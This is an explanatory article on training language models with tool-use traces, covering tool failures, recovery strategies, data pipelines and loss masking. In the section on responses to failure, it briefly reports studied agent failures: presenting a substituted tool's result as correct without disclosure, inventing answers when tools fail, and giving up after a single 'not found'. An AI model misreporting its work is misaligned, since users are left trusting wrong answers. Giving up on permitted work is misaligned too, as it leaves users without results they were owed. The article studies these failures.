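# Training language models on reasoning traces with tool outputs, and handling tools that fail

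## What a reasoning trace with tool outputs is, and how tools fail

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot look up today's exchange rate, run a program or open a file. Developers therefore give it tools, meaning software such as search engines, code interpreters and databases that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. A trace is the full record of one attempt at a task. It contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the text the tools returned (the tool outputs) and the final answer, in the order they occurred. Developers train models on large collections of traces, and this training largely determines how the models use tools.

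But tools can fail. A server might time out, a company might rename a field in its interface, or a database might return last month's figures. A clean trace, in which every tool worked correctly, contains no example of how to handle these failures. A model trained only on clean traces may therefore respond badly the first time a tool fails.

### One stream of tokens

A model might be asked to convert 1,250 dollars to euros using a tool that returns exchange rates. Before the task starts, the developer puts a description of the tool into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. The description gives the tool's name, purpose and parameters. The model first writes that it needs the current dollar-to-euro rate, then writes a call containing the tool's name and arguments. It ends the call with a special token, and generation stops. Software outside the model reads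 the call, runs the tool, inserts the output, 0.92, into the context and starts the model again. The model multiplies 1,250 by 0.92 and answers 1,150 euros.

Lambert writes in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that "the model's only power is emitting tokens." The outside software does everything else. A turn is one stretch of model text and the tool output returned in response. The currency task needs only one turn before the answer, but Lambert cites training environments for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, where one attempt can involve thousands of tool calls.

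OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Every message carries a role, such as user, assistant or tool, so the tokens mark which text came from the model and which came from outside. A tool call names its recipient in a header and ends with a different stop token from the one that ends a final answer. Normally the software drops old reasoning once the model has answered the user. After a tool call, it has to return the reasoning to the model along with the tool's output, because otherwise the model would continue with no record of why it made the call.

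The role marker shows where a piece of text came from but not whether it is true, so a wrong rate enters the context in the same form as a right one.

Two early papers set this pattern. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate thoughts, actions and observations while it answered questions through a simple Wikipedia interface, then fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 traces that had ended in correct answers. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed ReAct's gains on sequential tasks to prompt examples that closely resembled the test problems. In a hand-labelled sample of ReAct's failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model insert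 candidate calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept a call only if its result made the next stretch of text easier to predict by a set margin. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. Both selection rules favour traces in which the tool helped.

### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example traces token by token. At each position, the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers usually exclude tool outputs from this with a loss mask, because the model should not learn to predict an outside system. The model learns the format of a call, which tool to choose, and how traces usually continue after an output arrives. If no trace contains a timeout, the examples don't show how to respond to one.

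In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own traces, known as rollouts, and a program scores them. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. The reward is 1 if the answer is 1,150 euros and 0 otherwise.

A raw score of 1 says little until one knows how hard the task was. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to find out, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each rollout with the rest of its group:

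advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries the currency conversion eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same formula to math problems solved with tools, with rewards from a rule-based checker.

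Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If the model handles a timeout sensibly but then makes a mistake in the multiplication, the whole rollout counts as a failure, and training makes the sensible handling less likely along with the mistake. If the rate tool is down for all eight attempts and all eight score 0, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that task, however it behaved. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

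### How tools fail

A model-caused error is a call that was wrong when the model wrote it, such as one with invalid code, a misspelt argument or a date in the wrong format. A tool fault happens even though the call was correct. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, since it treats an output as reliable only if the input was accurate and the tool itself works. It also requires the context to be sufficient. For example, a robot that has not yet opened a cupboard cannot plan around what is inside, which is hardly the fault of its model or its tools.

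Failures can also be explicit or silent. An explicit failure comes with an error report, such as an error code or a timeout notice. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, provides a flag that marks a tool's result as an error. Under the standard, developers should pass these results to the model so that it can correct itself, and the calling software should set time limits. A tool that hangs produces no output, and a time limit converts the hang into a message the model can read. A silent failure produces well-formed output that is wrong, out of date or incomplete, with no error report.

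Models often make the noisy mistakes and tools the silent ones, but a model can also err silently. If it requests the exchange rate from Canadian dollars when the user meant US dollars, the tool returns a correct rate for the wrong currency. *RITE* (2026), a test of silent errors in shopping agents, therefore covers wrong values in tool inputs as well as in tool outputs.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault disappears on a retry, and a persistent one lasts for the whole task. In the testbed from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), timeouts, network errors and locked databases have a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while denied permissions, missing files, failed logins and truncated data never clear. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermittent kind that comes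 and goes in bursts.

The currency task can go wrong in four ways that between them cover most of this ground.

| What comes back from the rate tool | Kind of failure | Answer if the model carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the request timed out | Explicit, often transient | None, unless the model invents a rate |
| An error: the parameter "to" is now "target" | Explicit, persists until the call changes | None, unless the model invents a rate |
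| A rate of 9.2 | Silent, absurd value | 11,500 euros |
| A rate of 0.85 | Silent, plausible value | 1,062.50 euros |

The renamed parameter shows that it can be hard to tell whether the model or the tool's owner is at fault. If the description in the model's context still lists the old name, the model called the tool correctly and the owner broke it. If the description is up to date and the model used the old name out of habit from training, the error is the model's. The error message and the remedy are the same in both cases, provided the message reaches the model, which doesn't always happen. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposed change that the protocol's maintainers have since adopted, describes the coding editor Cursor sending a flight-booking tool dates in 2024 and repeating the same request three times. The surrounding software had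 caught the rejection, and the model never saw the reason for it.

Neither of the wrong rates comes with an error message, but 9.2 is easier to catch than 0.85. Sun and colleagues point out that a person who multiplies 120 by 131 on a calculator expects a result around 10,000 that ends in zero, and will doubt one that looks nothing like that. Similarly, anyone who knows that a dollar and a euro are worth roughly the same will doubt a rate of 9.2. A rate of 0.85 is plausible, and a tool might return it from a stale record. Of the four failures, it is the only one that leaves no sign of error in the output. The answer based on it looks complete but is 87.50 euros short.

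It is hard to say how common each kind of failure is in practice. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most failures of the tools themselves are silent. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify bug reports and proposed fixes from 1,774 public repositories of Model Context Protocol tools, and had two researchers check a sample. In the resulting profile, 71.2% of failures were explicit errors, 19.1% were silent errors of content, and 9.7% were delays and hangs. About a fifth of the silent errors were outputs of the wrong type or structure, which an automatic format check could catch.

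These figures probably understate the share of silent failures, because people only report bugs they notice. They probably understate transient faults too. Persistent faults account for 91.3% of the profile and transient ones for under 1%, but Iannillo and colleagues warn that GitHub, the code-hosting site they drew on, over-represents failures that last and can be reproduced. Few people file a report about a timeout that went away. Because the figures come from user complaints, they show reasonably well what can go wrong but are a poor measure of how often it does.

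### Four responses

When a tool fails, a model can retry, switch to another tool, check the output against a second source, or stop and report the problem. Each of these responses helps with some kinds of failure and makes others worse.

Retrying suits transient explicit failures, especially timeouts. At the odds in Kaynar and colleagues' testbed, three retries would clear seven out of eight such faults. The error code can help show whether a retry is worthwhile. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents the ToolMaze benchmark, in which codes such as 503 (service temporarily unavailable) and 429 (too many requests) mark faults that clear after one call, while 410 (permanently removed) and 403 (forbidden) mark faults that do not. Real services are less predictable, and sometimes the only way to learn whether a fault is transient is to try again. This is harmless with a rate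 tool, but a tool that books flights may make a second booking if the first request went through before the connection dropped.

When the model causes an error, it has to change the call before retrying, which Sun and colleagues call refining the input. This also works for the renamed parameter, regardless of who was at fault. The model reads the new name in the error message and uses it in the next request, since repeating the old request would produce the same error.

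When a fault is persistent and changing the call won't help, the model should switch to another tool if one is available. It could use another rate service, but it should use a tool that returns last year's average rate only if it tells the user about the substitution. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, lists this kind of undisclosed substitution among its failure patterns: the agent uses the wrong tool and presents the result as if it were correct.

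Silent failures call for a check against a second source, because retrying the same tool can mislead. If the bad rate was a momentary glitch, a retry returns a different number, which reveals the fault. If the fault is persistent, the tool returns 0.85 again, which looks like confirmation. An independent service that returns 0.92 reveals the conflict but not which rate is right. The model can then consult a third source or give the user both figures.

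The harder problem is what would prompt the model to check in the first place. A result of 9.2 is reason enough by itself. To catch 0.85, the model would have to check routinely, which takes an extra call each time. Models are also much worse at recovering from silent failures than from explicit ones (by about 37 percentage points in Zhu and colleagues' tests). Checking everything would be wasteful. Sun and colleagues suggest intervening only when the error is large enough to damage the task, so a gap of 87.50 euros is worth checking on an invoice but perhaps not in a rough holiday budget. However, the model can't work out the size of the gap from 0.85 alone.

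Stopping to report the problem is appropriate when a fault persists and there is no alternative, or when sources conflict and the model cannot resolve the conflict. Zhu and colleagues count it as a successful recovery in tasks where no other route exists. Kaynar and colleagues grade an honest "the data is unavailable" separately from an invented answer, because someone who receives the honest report can act on it. For example, a user who learns that the rate tool is down can look the rate up. But stopping too early is also a fault. *AgentAbstain* also records agents that gave up after one "not found" result when they could have made another attempt.

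## Collecting traces that contain real or simulated tool outputs

To learn from examples how to retry, switch tools or stop, a model needs some examples that contain a failure. Whether a dataset has them depends on how developers collect the traces. Most pipelines described in 2025 and 2026 follow roughly the same procedure. Developers choose tasks with answers that a program can check, supply tools, let a model attempt each task, and record what the tools return. They then check the result and convert the record into the format of the model that will train on it (the student).

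### From task to training example

An attempt is only useful for training if the developer can tell whether it succeeded. Mathematics problems come with known answers. For programming, DeepSeek collected bug reports from GitHub along with the code changes that fixed them, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. It kept a bug only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

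Other tasks have many acceptable answers but are still easy to check. One DeepSeek task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and stays within spending limits that depend on the price of the second day's hotel. Finding such an itinerary takes a lot of searching, but a short program can check one. DeepSeek had a model build these tasks. The model collected data from the internet into a database, wrote tools for querying it, and then wrote a simple task with a solution and a checking program. The solution could reach the data only through the tools, so a working solution proved that the tools were sufficient. The model then made the task harder in stages, adding tools when needed.

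Next, a model attempts the tasks. For supervised fine-tuning this is usually a stronger model, called the teacher, and for reinforcement learning it is the student itself. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) used three teachers and two agent frameworks (the software that passes calls and outputs between the model and the tools) to vary the traces. DeepSeek had separate traces of reasoning and tool use but needed traces that combined them, so it prompted the model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The model did this unreliably, but it succeeded often enough to give reinforcement learning something to reward.

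Checks differ in strictness. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares the database at the end of an attempt with the one a correct solution would produce. Prices and quantities must match exactly, free text only has to match in meaning, and automatically generated IDs are ignored. With a language model as the judge instead, the trained model averaged 36.5 rather than 38.5 on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that uses a written rubric for each task. Xu and colleagues' judge has no reference answer and rates whether a trace fulfils the request and whether it does so without wasted steps.

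It is hard to find out how many attempts developers throw away. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) complains that the developers of five leading models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 among them, released neither their synthetic datasets nor detailed procedures. Some figures do exist:

| Pipeline | Starting point | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1.53 million traces | 119,300 for fine-tuning (8%) |
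| Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath* | 392,000 hard math problems | 346,000 with a correct text solution, then 302,000 after adding tool calls |
| DeepSeek, synthetic environments | "thousands" of tasks | 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments |

These pass rates are not comparable. Xu and colleagues had already filtered the 1.53 million and wanted a smaller, balanced set of the best. DeepSeek set a low bar, keeping any task its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

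The last step, converting the format, can matter more than any other step in the pipeline. Luo and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 traces and added their cleaning steps one at a time. With raw traces, the model scored 35.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Making the markers around code and outputs consistent raised this to 47.4%, the largest gain from any single step. Conversion can also lose information. DeepSeek's format, like OpenAI's, keeps reasoning after a tool call but drops it when the user sends a new message. Some coding frameworks return tool outputs as user messages, so the model may lose its reasoning after every call.

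### Live tools, executable environments and imitations

The outputs in a trace can come from a live tool, a program written to stand in for one, or a language model that imitates one.

Xu and colleagues used live tools, narrowing about 2,800 Model Context Protocol servers (programs that each offer a set of tools) to 495, which together offer more than 2,000 tools. The outputs are authentic, but Xu and colleagues call real execution slow and costly, and they plan to train a model to simulate it. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, gives rate limits and instability at scale as reasons for not using live servers in its rollouts. Tu and colleagues add that safety policies restrict what an agent may do on a live service. A developer can let a model look up thousands of real flights but can hardly let it book them, so data from live tools tends to contain few tasks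 that change anything. Live tools also make checking harder, because the same search may support the right answer in June but not in December.

Some real tools avoid most of these problems because developers can run them on their own machines. A code interpreter normally returns the same output for the same program and doesn't need an outside company's permission. Luo and colleagues spread theirs over a cluster of isolated machines, which cut the delay per call from 175 seconds to 1.2 seconds. DeepSeek used real search services, coding tools and notebooks for 80,850 of its 85,267 reinforcement learning tasks (95%), but a model wrote the questions for the 50,275 search tasks among them. Agent data that a technical report describes as synthetic may therefore combine synthetic questions with real tools.

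An executable synthetic environment is ordinary code backed by a database. An exchange-rate tool in one would read from a table and return 0.92 for dollars to euros until the table changed. Tu and colleagues start with only the name of a domain, such as job seeking. A language model writes descriptions of the tools, works out which database tables they need, and writes the code. A second model writes tests, and a third repairs whatever fails them. This produced 16 domains with about 50 tools each. The SynthAPI pipeline in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) has Gemini 3.1 Pro write whole shopping, music and finance apps, with its internet access switched off. These environments take effort to build, but each call afterwards costs almost nothing, and the developer can reset the database between attempts.

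The testing seems to pay off. Tu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without checking that the tools and tasks actually ran:

| τ²-Bench tasks | Untrained | Trained, no execution checks | Trained, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 38.4 | 42.3 | 50.9 |
| Airline | 30.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| Telecom | 21.5 | 25.2 | 27.2 |

The failures here came from broken environments, such as a task to refund an order that did not exist. In many such tasks, probably nothing the model did could have earned the reward. The result is therefore little evidence that training data is spoiled by failures the model can recover from, such as a timeout that one retry would clear.

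An imitated tool needs no code. Instead, a language model reads the tool's description and the call, then writes a plausible output. In *K2-Horizon*, the imitating model also sees the earlier calls in the session, and it checks that the call includes every required argument, has no invented ones, and uses the right types. Because the tools don't have to be implemented, it is easy to cover a huge range of them. Kimi K2's collection had over 3,000 real tool descriptions and more than 20,000 invented ones, and *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) released 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. The drawback is that every tool call requires a call to a language model.

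The weakness of simulated tools is that no real tool produces the output. *EnvScaler* (2026) argues that they hallucinate, contradict themselves and lose track of changes that earlier calls made. Kimi K2's simulator addresses the last problem by updating a stored state after each call. *GTM* (2025) trained a model specifically to imitate tools. It found that the model could replace a real search service but not fully replace a document-retrieval system, and that the model needed further training to imitate a specialized evaluator of code for graphics chips.

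A simulated rate tool might return 0.92 on one call and 0.94 on the next, with neither number based on a real rate. If a loss mask excludes tool outputs, the student doesn't learn these numbers, but it still learns from what the teacher wrote after reading them. If the teacher ignores the contradiction, the student may learn to do the same. Still, Castellani and colleagues found that training on simulated tools improved Qwen3 models on several benchmarks, including ones with real services. Simulation therefore seems good enough for teaching ordinary tool use.

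| Source of outputs | Cost | Repeatability | Realism | Failures that occur without extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live tool | Slow, rate-limited, sometimes paid | Low, because outputs change | High | Timeouts, outages, changed interfaces, stale data |
| Executable environment | High to build, low per call | High | Depends on the code and the invented data | Rejections of invalid calls |
| Imitating model | Low to set up, one model call per tool call | Low unless the developer stores the outputs | Plausible, but weak on state and specialist tools | Invented or contradictory values |

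Many developers combine real and simulated tool outputs. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K2, used simulated outputs for breadth and real sandboxes for programming, where it could run test suites. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes environments that mix real services, executable tools and simulated parts.

The last column of the table matters most for robustness. Executable environments produce some errors. Tu and colleagues' tests require a tool to reject invalid input with the proper error message, so a student that sends a badly formatted date will see the rejection and can learn to correct the format. The tests also require every valid call to return a meaningful output, which is sensible for an environment that a model is supposed to explore but excludes tool faults by definition.

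### Adding tool calls to reasoning that already exists

Developers have far more text-only reasoning than tool-use traces, and some pipelines convert text-only reasoning into tool-use traces. Luo and colleagues split long, text-only mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1 into segments of 3,000 tokens and asked a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, to replace the heavy calculations with code. Simple arithmetic stayed as text so that the student would not learn to call a tool for everything. The teacher also wrote the output it expected from the code.

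This creates a problem of order. A model normally reads a tool's output before deciding what to write next, but in a converted trace the later reasoning was written before the tool call was added. Suppose the original text included a currency conversion worked out by hand as 1,150 euros, then a trip budget based on that figure. A teacher replaces the calculation with code that prints 1,062.50 when it is run, but the next sentence still uses 1,150. A student that trains on this trace learns that it can ignore a tool output.

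Luo and colleagues run every piece of inserted code and replace the teacher's guessed output with the real one. If the code crashes, the teacher tries a limited number of other versions, and if none works, they restore the original text. A separate model then checks that the reasoning still fits the output. If the reasoning doesn't fit, they remove the trace or turn it back into plain text. In their step-by-step test, making sure that the code ran raised the AIME score from 47.4% to 52.8%, and inserting the real outputs raised it to 56.3%.

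These checks remove contradictions, but they can't make the later reasoning depend on the tool's output. In the traces that survive, the output only confirmed what the text already contained. The student therefore sees few cases, if any, in which an unexpected output makes the model change course, which is what it needs to do when an output is wrong or missing. Reinforcement learning can supply some of this experience later, because the student then reads each output before it continues, and Luo and colleagues add such a stage.

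Other pipelines rely less on real tools. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) generates whole tool-use conversations from ordinary text, without any predefined tools. Source text is plentiful, but the invented tool outputs can't be replaced with real ones because there are no existing tools to run. For research tasks, *Youtu-LLM* (2025) starts from finished academic papers and legal decisions and reconstructs the searches that could have led to them, but it sends the queries to a real search service and treats a search as correct when it finds a source that the document cites.

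### Where the faults disappear

A pipeline that uses live tools loses most of the many tool faults it should collect, starting before any trace is recorded.

Xu and colleagues cut their 2,800 servers to 871 by leaving out those they could not reach remotely or that needed an account. They then sent test questions to every tool and dropped another 376 servers, 43% of those left, because they had tools that returned errors or malfunctioned. *K2-Horizon* likewise keeps only servers that an agent can reach and whose tools return real data. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping only tasks whose tool definitions match the live server, which excludes the renamed parameter from the currency example. These filters are reasonable quality control, but they select for tools that work as expected.

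The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues filter tasks using six ratings, one of which is stability, meaning whether the tool outputs stay the same over time and across locations. DeepSeek's rule of at least one success in 100 attempts removes any task that its model could never solve. It would also remove a task whose only tool was permanently down, because a checker that expects an itinerary would score an honest report of the outage as a failure. Xu and colleagues include 40,000 examples, a third of their fine-tuning set, in which the available tools don't fit the request. But they keep these only if the model makes no tool call, so the examples teach the student to decline after reading the list of tools, but not after a tool fails.

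Software can also hide faults while the model works. Programs that call outside services often retry a failed request before returning anything, so the model makes one call and receives one good output. Luo and colleagues' pipeline does something similar when it rewrites crashed code, because most of the finished traces contain only the version that ran without crashing.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't run any tools, since the student model reads stored outputs from the recording. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) mention the absence of runtime variance as an advantage of this in *Thinking with Programming Vision*. Storing outputs preserves any faults in the recording but adds no new ones. If a developer also uses the stored outputs to answer tool calls in new attempts, a call that worked once will work every time.

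The final filter usually does the most damage, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that each call has a 5% chance of a tool fault, independent of the others. The share of attempts that meet at least one fault is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

where n is the number of calls. For ten calls this is 1 − 0.599, or about 40%. A developer who collects 1,000 ten-call attempts will record about 500 faults, spread over roughly 401 attempts. Xu and colleagues exclude traces with failures in tool responses. A filter like that would leave 599 traces with 5,990 tool outputs, and not one of the outputs would report a failure. After deployment, the student would meet a fault about once every twenty calls.

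The filter also removes long tasks more often than short ones. At the same 5% fault rate, it would discard 14% of three-call attempts but 75% of those with 27 calls, the average for hard problems in Luo and colleagues' reinforcement learning. Silent retries reduce this loss, but they also hide faults from the traces. If each retry has an even chance of clearing a fault, three retries reduce the visible fault rate to about 0.6%, and only 6% of ten-call attempts would then show a fault.

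Real faults are not independent. A server outage may spoil every call in one attempt and none in the next. A 5% fault rate could therefore affect far fewer than 40% of attempts, but the filter would still remove every affected attempt.

A filter that looks only at the final answer is less strict. If the teacher solves 90% of the undisturbed attempts and half of the disturbed ones, the developer keeps about 740 of the 1,000, and 27% of those contain a fault that the teacher overcame. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes a similar setup, in which a simulator is designed to produce some partial failures and a judge keeps the traces that succeed anyway. This kind of filter removes traces in which the teacher honestly reports that a task can't be done, unless the rubric counts such a report as a success.

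A filter that looks for error messages won't catch silent failures. If the rate tool wrongly returns 0.85, the trace may end in 1,062.50 euros. A developer who knows the right answer can check against it and remove the trace, but without a reference answer the trace may well stay in the dataset. If the teacher consulted a second rate service and caught the mistake, that trace would contain an extra call, and a judge that rates conciseness might even score it lower than the incorrect one.

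Some developers use failures instead of discarding them. The Sage pipeline records a "retry" link wherever an alternative tool succeeded after a failure, and it builds new tasks from a map of these links. The developers of Youtu-LLM hide some sources or top-ranked results from the search tool at random steps. They also keep failed research traces and add an analysis of what went wrong. Guo and colleagues devote one of their five task types to error handling. Luo and colleagues turned 30,000 failed traces into 14,000 examples of repair, about 4% of their final 316,000 examples.

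An example of recovery from one kind of failure may not help with another. In Luo and colleagues' repairs, the model reads an error message, finds the fault in its own code and rewrites it. Rewriting the code is the wrong response when the code was correct and the sandbox crashed. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes synthetic training environments as often idealized compared with the ones where models are deployed. A student model can learn to debug its own code in an environment whose tools never fail.

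## Which parts of a trace the model is trained to produce

Developers usually train a model only on the kinds of text it will have to write after deployment, using a loss mask to exclude the rest of the trace from the loss. The standard mask assigns 1 to each token in the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to each token in prompts and tool outputs. With this mask, a trace that contains a timeout trains the model to respond to the timeout notice but not to write one.

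### The mask in the formula

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. In supervised fine-tuning, for a trace with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and a mask m, it is

loss = − Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 5% adds 3.0. A token with a mask of 0 adds nothing, whatever its probability. Training programs commonly divide the sum by the number of tokens with a mask of 1.

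The condition "all tokens before xₜ" includes the masked ones, so in the currency task the model learns to write 1,150 after reading 0.92. Training also changes how the model reads the output, because the probability of 1,150 depends on the model's internal representation of 0.92, and training also updates the weights that compute this representation.

The mask therefore does not protect against bad tool outputs, because the student still learns from whatever the teacher wrote after reading them. Some developers also mask the model's own faulty steps, as the next section discusses.

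Reinforcement learning needs the same mask, because a rollout also mixes the model's text with the tool's. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with a search tool that returned passages from Wikipedia. For each rollout, their objective (which training makes large) has this form:

objective = (1 ÷ Σ mₜ) × Σ mₜ × min(rₜ × Aₜ, clip(rₜ, 0.8, 1.2) × Aₜ)

Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected. The ratio rₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout, so it starts at 1. The clip keeps any single update small. Once a token in a good rollout has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no more gain. Dividing by Σ mₜ averages over only the tokens the model wrote, so a long search result doesn't reduce their weight.

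The full objective also contains a small penalty for drifting from the original model, and Jin and colleagues apply the mask to that penalty too. Otherwise, it would partly measure changes in how well the model predicts Wikipedia text.

### What happens without a mask

Suppose a trace has 40 tokens of reasoning, a 25-token tool call, a 300-token tool output and a 30-token answer.

| Part of the trace | Tokens | Share of trained tokens without a mask | Share with a mask |
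|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 40 | 10% | 42% |
| Tool call | 25 | 6% | 26% |
| Tool output | 300 | 76% | 0% |
| Final answer | 30 | 8% | 32% |

Without the mask, 76% of the trained tokens are text that the model never has to write. If the training program averages over all tokens, each of the model's own tokens counts about a quarter as much as it would with the mask. The tool call makes up only 6% of the trained tokens, even though it has to be exactly right for the tool to run.

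In supervised fine-tuning, leaving tool outputs unmasked mostly wastes training effort, but it also trains the model to write plausible tool outputs, which is a problem if the model ever fails to stop after a call. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards or punishes the model for the tool's text as if the model had chosen it. For example, unmasked training makes the tool's correct rate of 0.92 less likely if the rollout fails because of a multiplication error, and makes a timeout notice more likely if the rollout succeeds after the timeout. The model may also assign very low probability to the tool's tokens, which can produce large, erratic updates.

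The effect of the mask varies. Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, an older method related to GRPO in which a second model estimates how well a rollout is going. Averaged over seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of questions correctly with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it. The unmasked 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than an off-the-shelf model of the same size that received search results along with the question (27.0%).

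Jin and colleagues describe the masked models as consistently better, but the small model did worse with the mask on two of the seven datasets, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Both gaps are tiny, and the one on Bamboogle amounts to two of its 125 questions.

The effect was much smaller in a second comparison. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine during training with a language model that writes search results (some of them deliberately useless, which a later section covers). Their Llama-3.2-3B base model averaged 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without. Its scores were higher with the mask on five question sets and the same on the other two. They call the drop without a mask significant, but 1.5 points is not much, and they don't indicate how much repeated runs would differ.

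The two experiments differ in model family, training algorithm and reward, so it is hard to say why one gap is so much larger than the other. The tool outputs may be one reason. The simulated search engine returned five snippets of about 30 words, while Jin and colleagues allowed up to 500 tokens of Wikipedia text per search. With shorter outputs, a mask would have fewer tokens to remove. Text from a language model may also be easier for another language model to predict, which would make the unwanted updates smaller.

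### When the model writes the tool output itself

The usual reason for masking a tool's output is that the model didn't write it. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where this reason doesn't apply. Its models had no search engine during training. In a single pass, they wrote a query, wrote the search results from memory, and continued reasoning. Training on those results would have been legitimate because the models had generated them.

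Masking the self-written results still raised the scores of both Llama models in the comparison, which have 3 and 8 billion parameters. The masked models also searched more often and reasoned at greater length. Fan and colleagues think the mask stops a model from copying the retrieved information and forces it to engage with the reasoning. That explanation is a guess, but the result suggests that masking does more than keep a model from training on text it didn't write.

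The same work contains a result that points the other way. In a second experiment, the models had no correct answers to learn from. Each model answered a question 32 times, and the reward went to the rollouts that agreed with the majority. Here three of the four models did better without the mask:

| Model | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 44.8 |
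| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.3 | 48.4 |

These models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The reversal may also be due to the setting, in which the "search results" come from the model's own memory. Training on them is therefore practice in recalling facts, which is most of what these questions require. The same training would not help a model recall facts it cannot have memorized, such as today's exchange rate.

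Training without the mask may also make models worse at using a real search engine. Fan and colleagues later connected some of their models to one. Of the four models trained with the mask and correct answers, three improved, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which went from 35.2 to 41.8. Two models from the majority-vote experiment, both trained without the mask, got slightly worse. Llama went from 56.1 to 54.5 and the small Qwen from 43.5 to 42.9. Fan and colleagues say these models rely too much on their internal knowledge. The two groups also differ in their rewards and training questions, so this doesn't show that the missing mask caused the decline.

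### Masks that go wrong

A trace starts as a list of messages, which code called a chat template turns into a single stream of tokens. The mask has to line up with that stream exactly. It is easy to misalign the mask without noticing, because training runs normally and the loss falls either way. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, has a chapter titled "The Masking Bug That Silently Kills SFT".

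The way templates work can lead to a few mistakes. If a template joins a tool output to the model's message, code that puts a 1 on every token in that message trains the model to write the output. A mask may also put a 1 only on the last message, so the model learns to answer but never to call a tool. If the mask leaves out the special token that ends a call, the model doesn't learn to stop there, and after asking for an exchange rate it may write the rate itself. A developer can catch all three mistakes by printing and reading the tokens that have a mask of 1.

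Some text is hard to classify. When a model in the *Search-R1* experiments wrote neither a search nor an answer, the software added "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the rollout. This reads like the model's reasoning, but the model didn't write it, so by the standard rule it should get a mask value of 0. Jin and colleagues define the mask only for text that the model generated and text that the search engine returned, so their definition doesn't cover this sentence. Error messages from the surrounding software are similarly hard to classify in any trace that contains a malformed call.

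The choice of which of the model's own tokens to train on can change its behaviour a great deal, even when tool outputs are correctly masked. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own traces and a teacher model scores every token the student wrote. A token's advantage is its log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the student, so training encourages tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. Tool outputs and user replies stay in the context but get no score.

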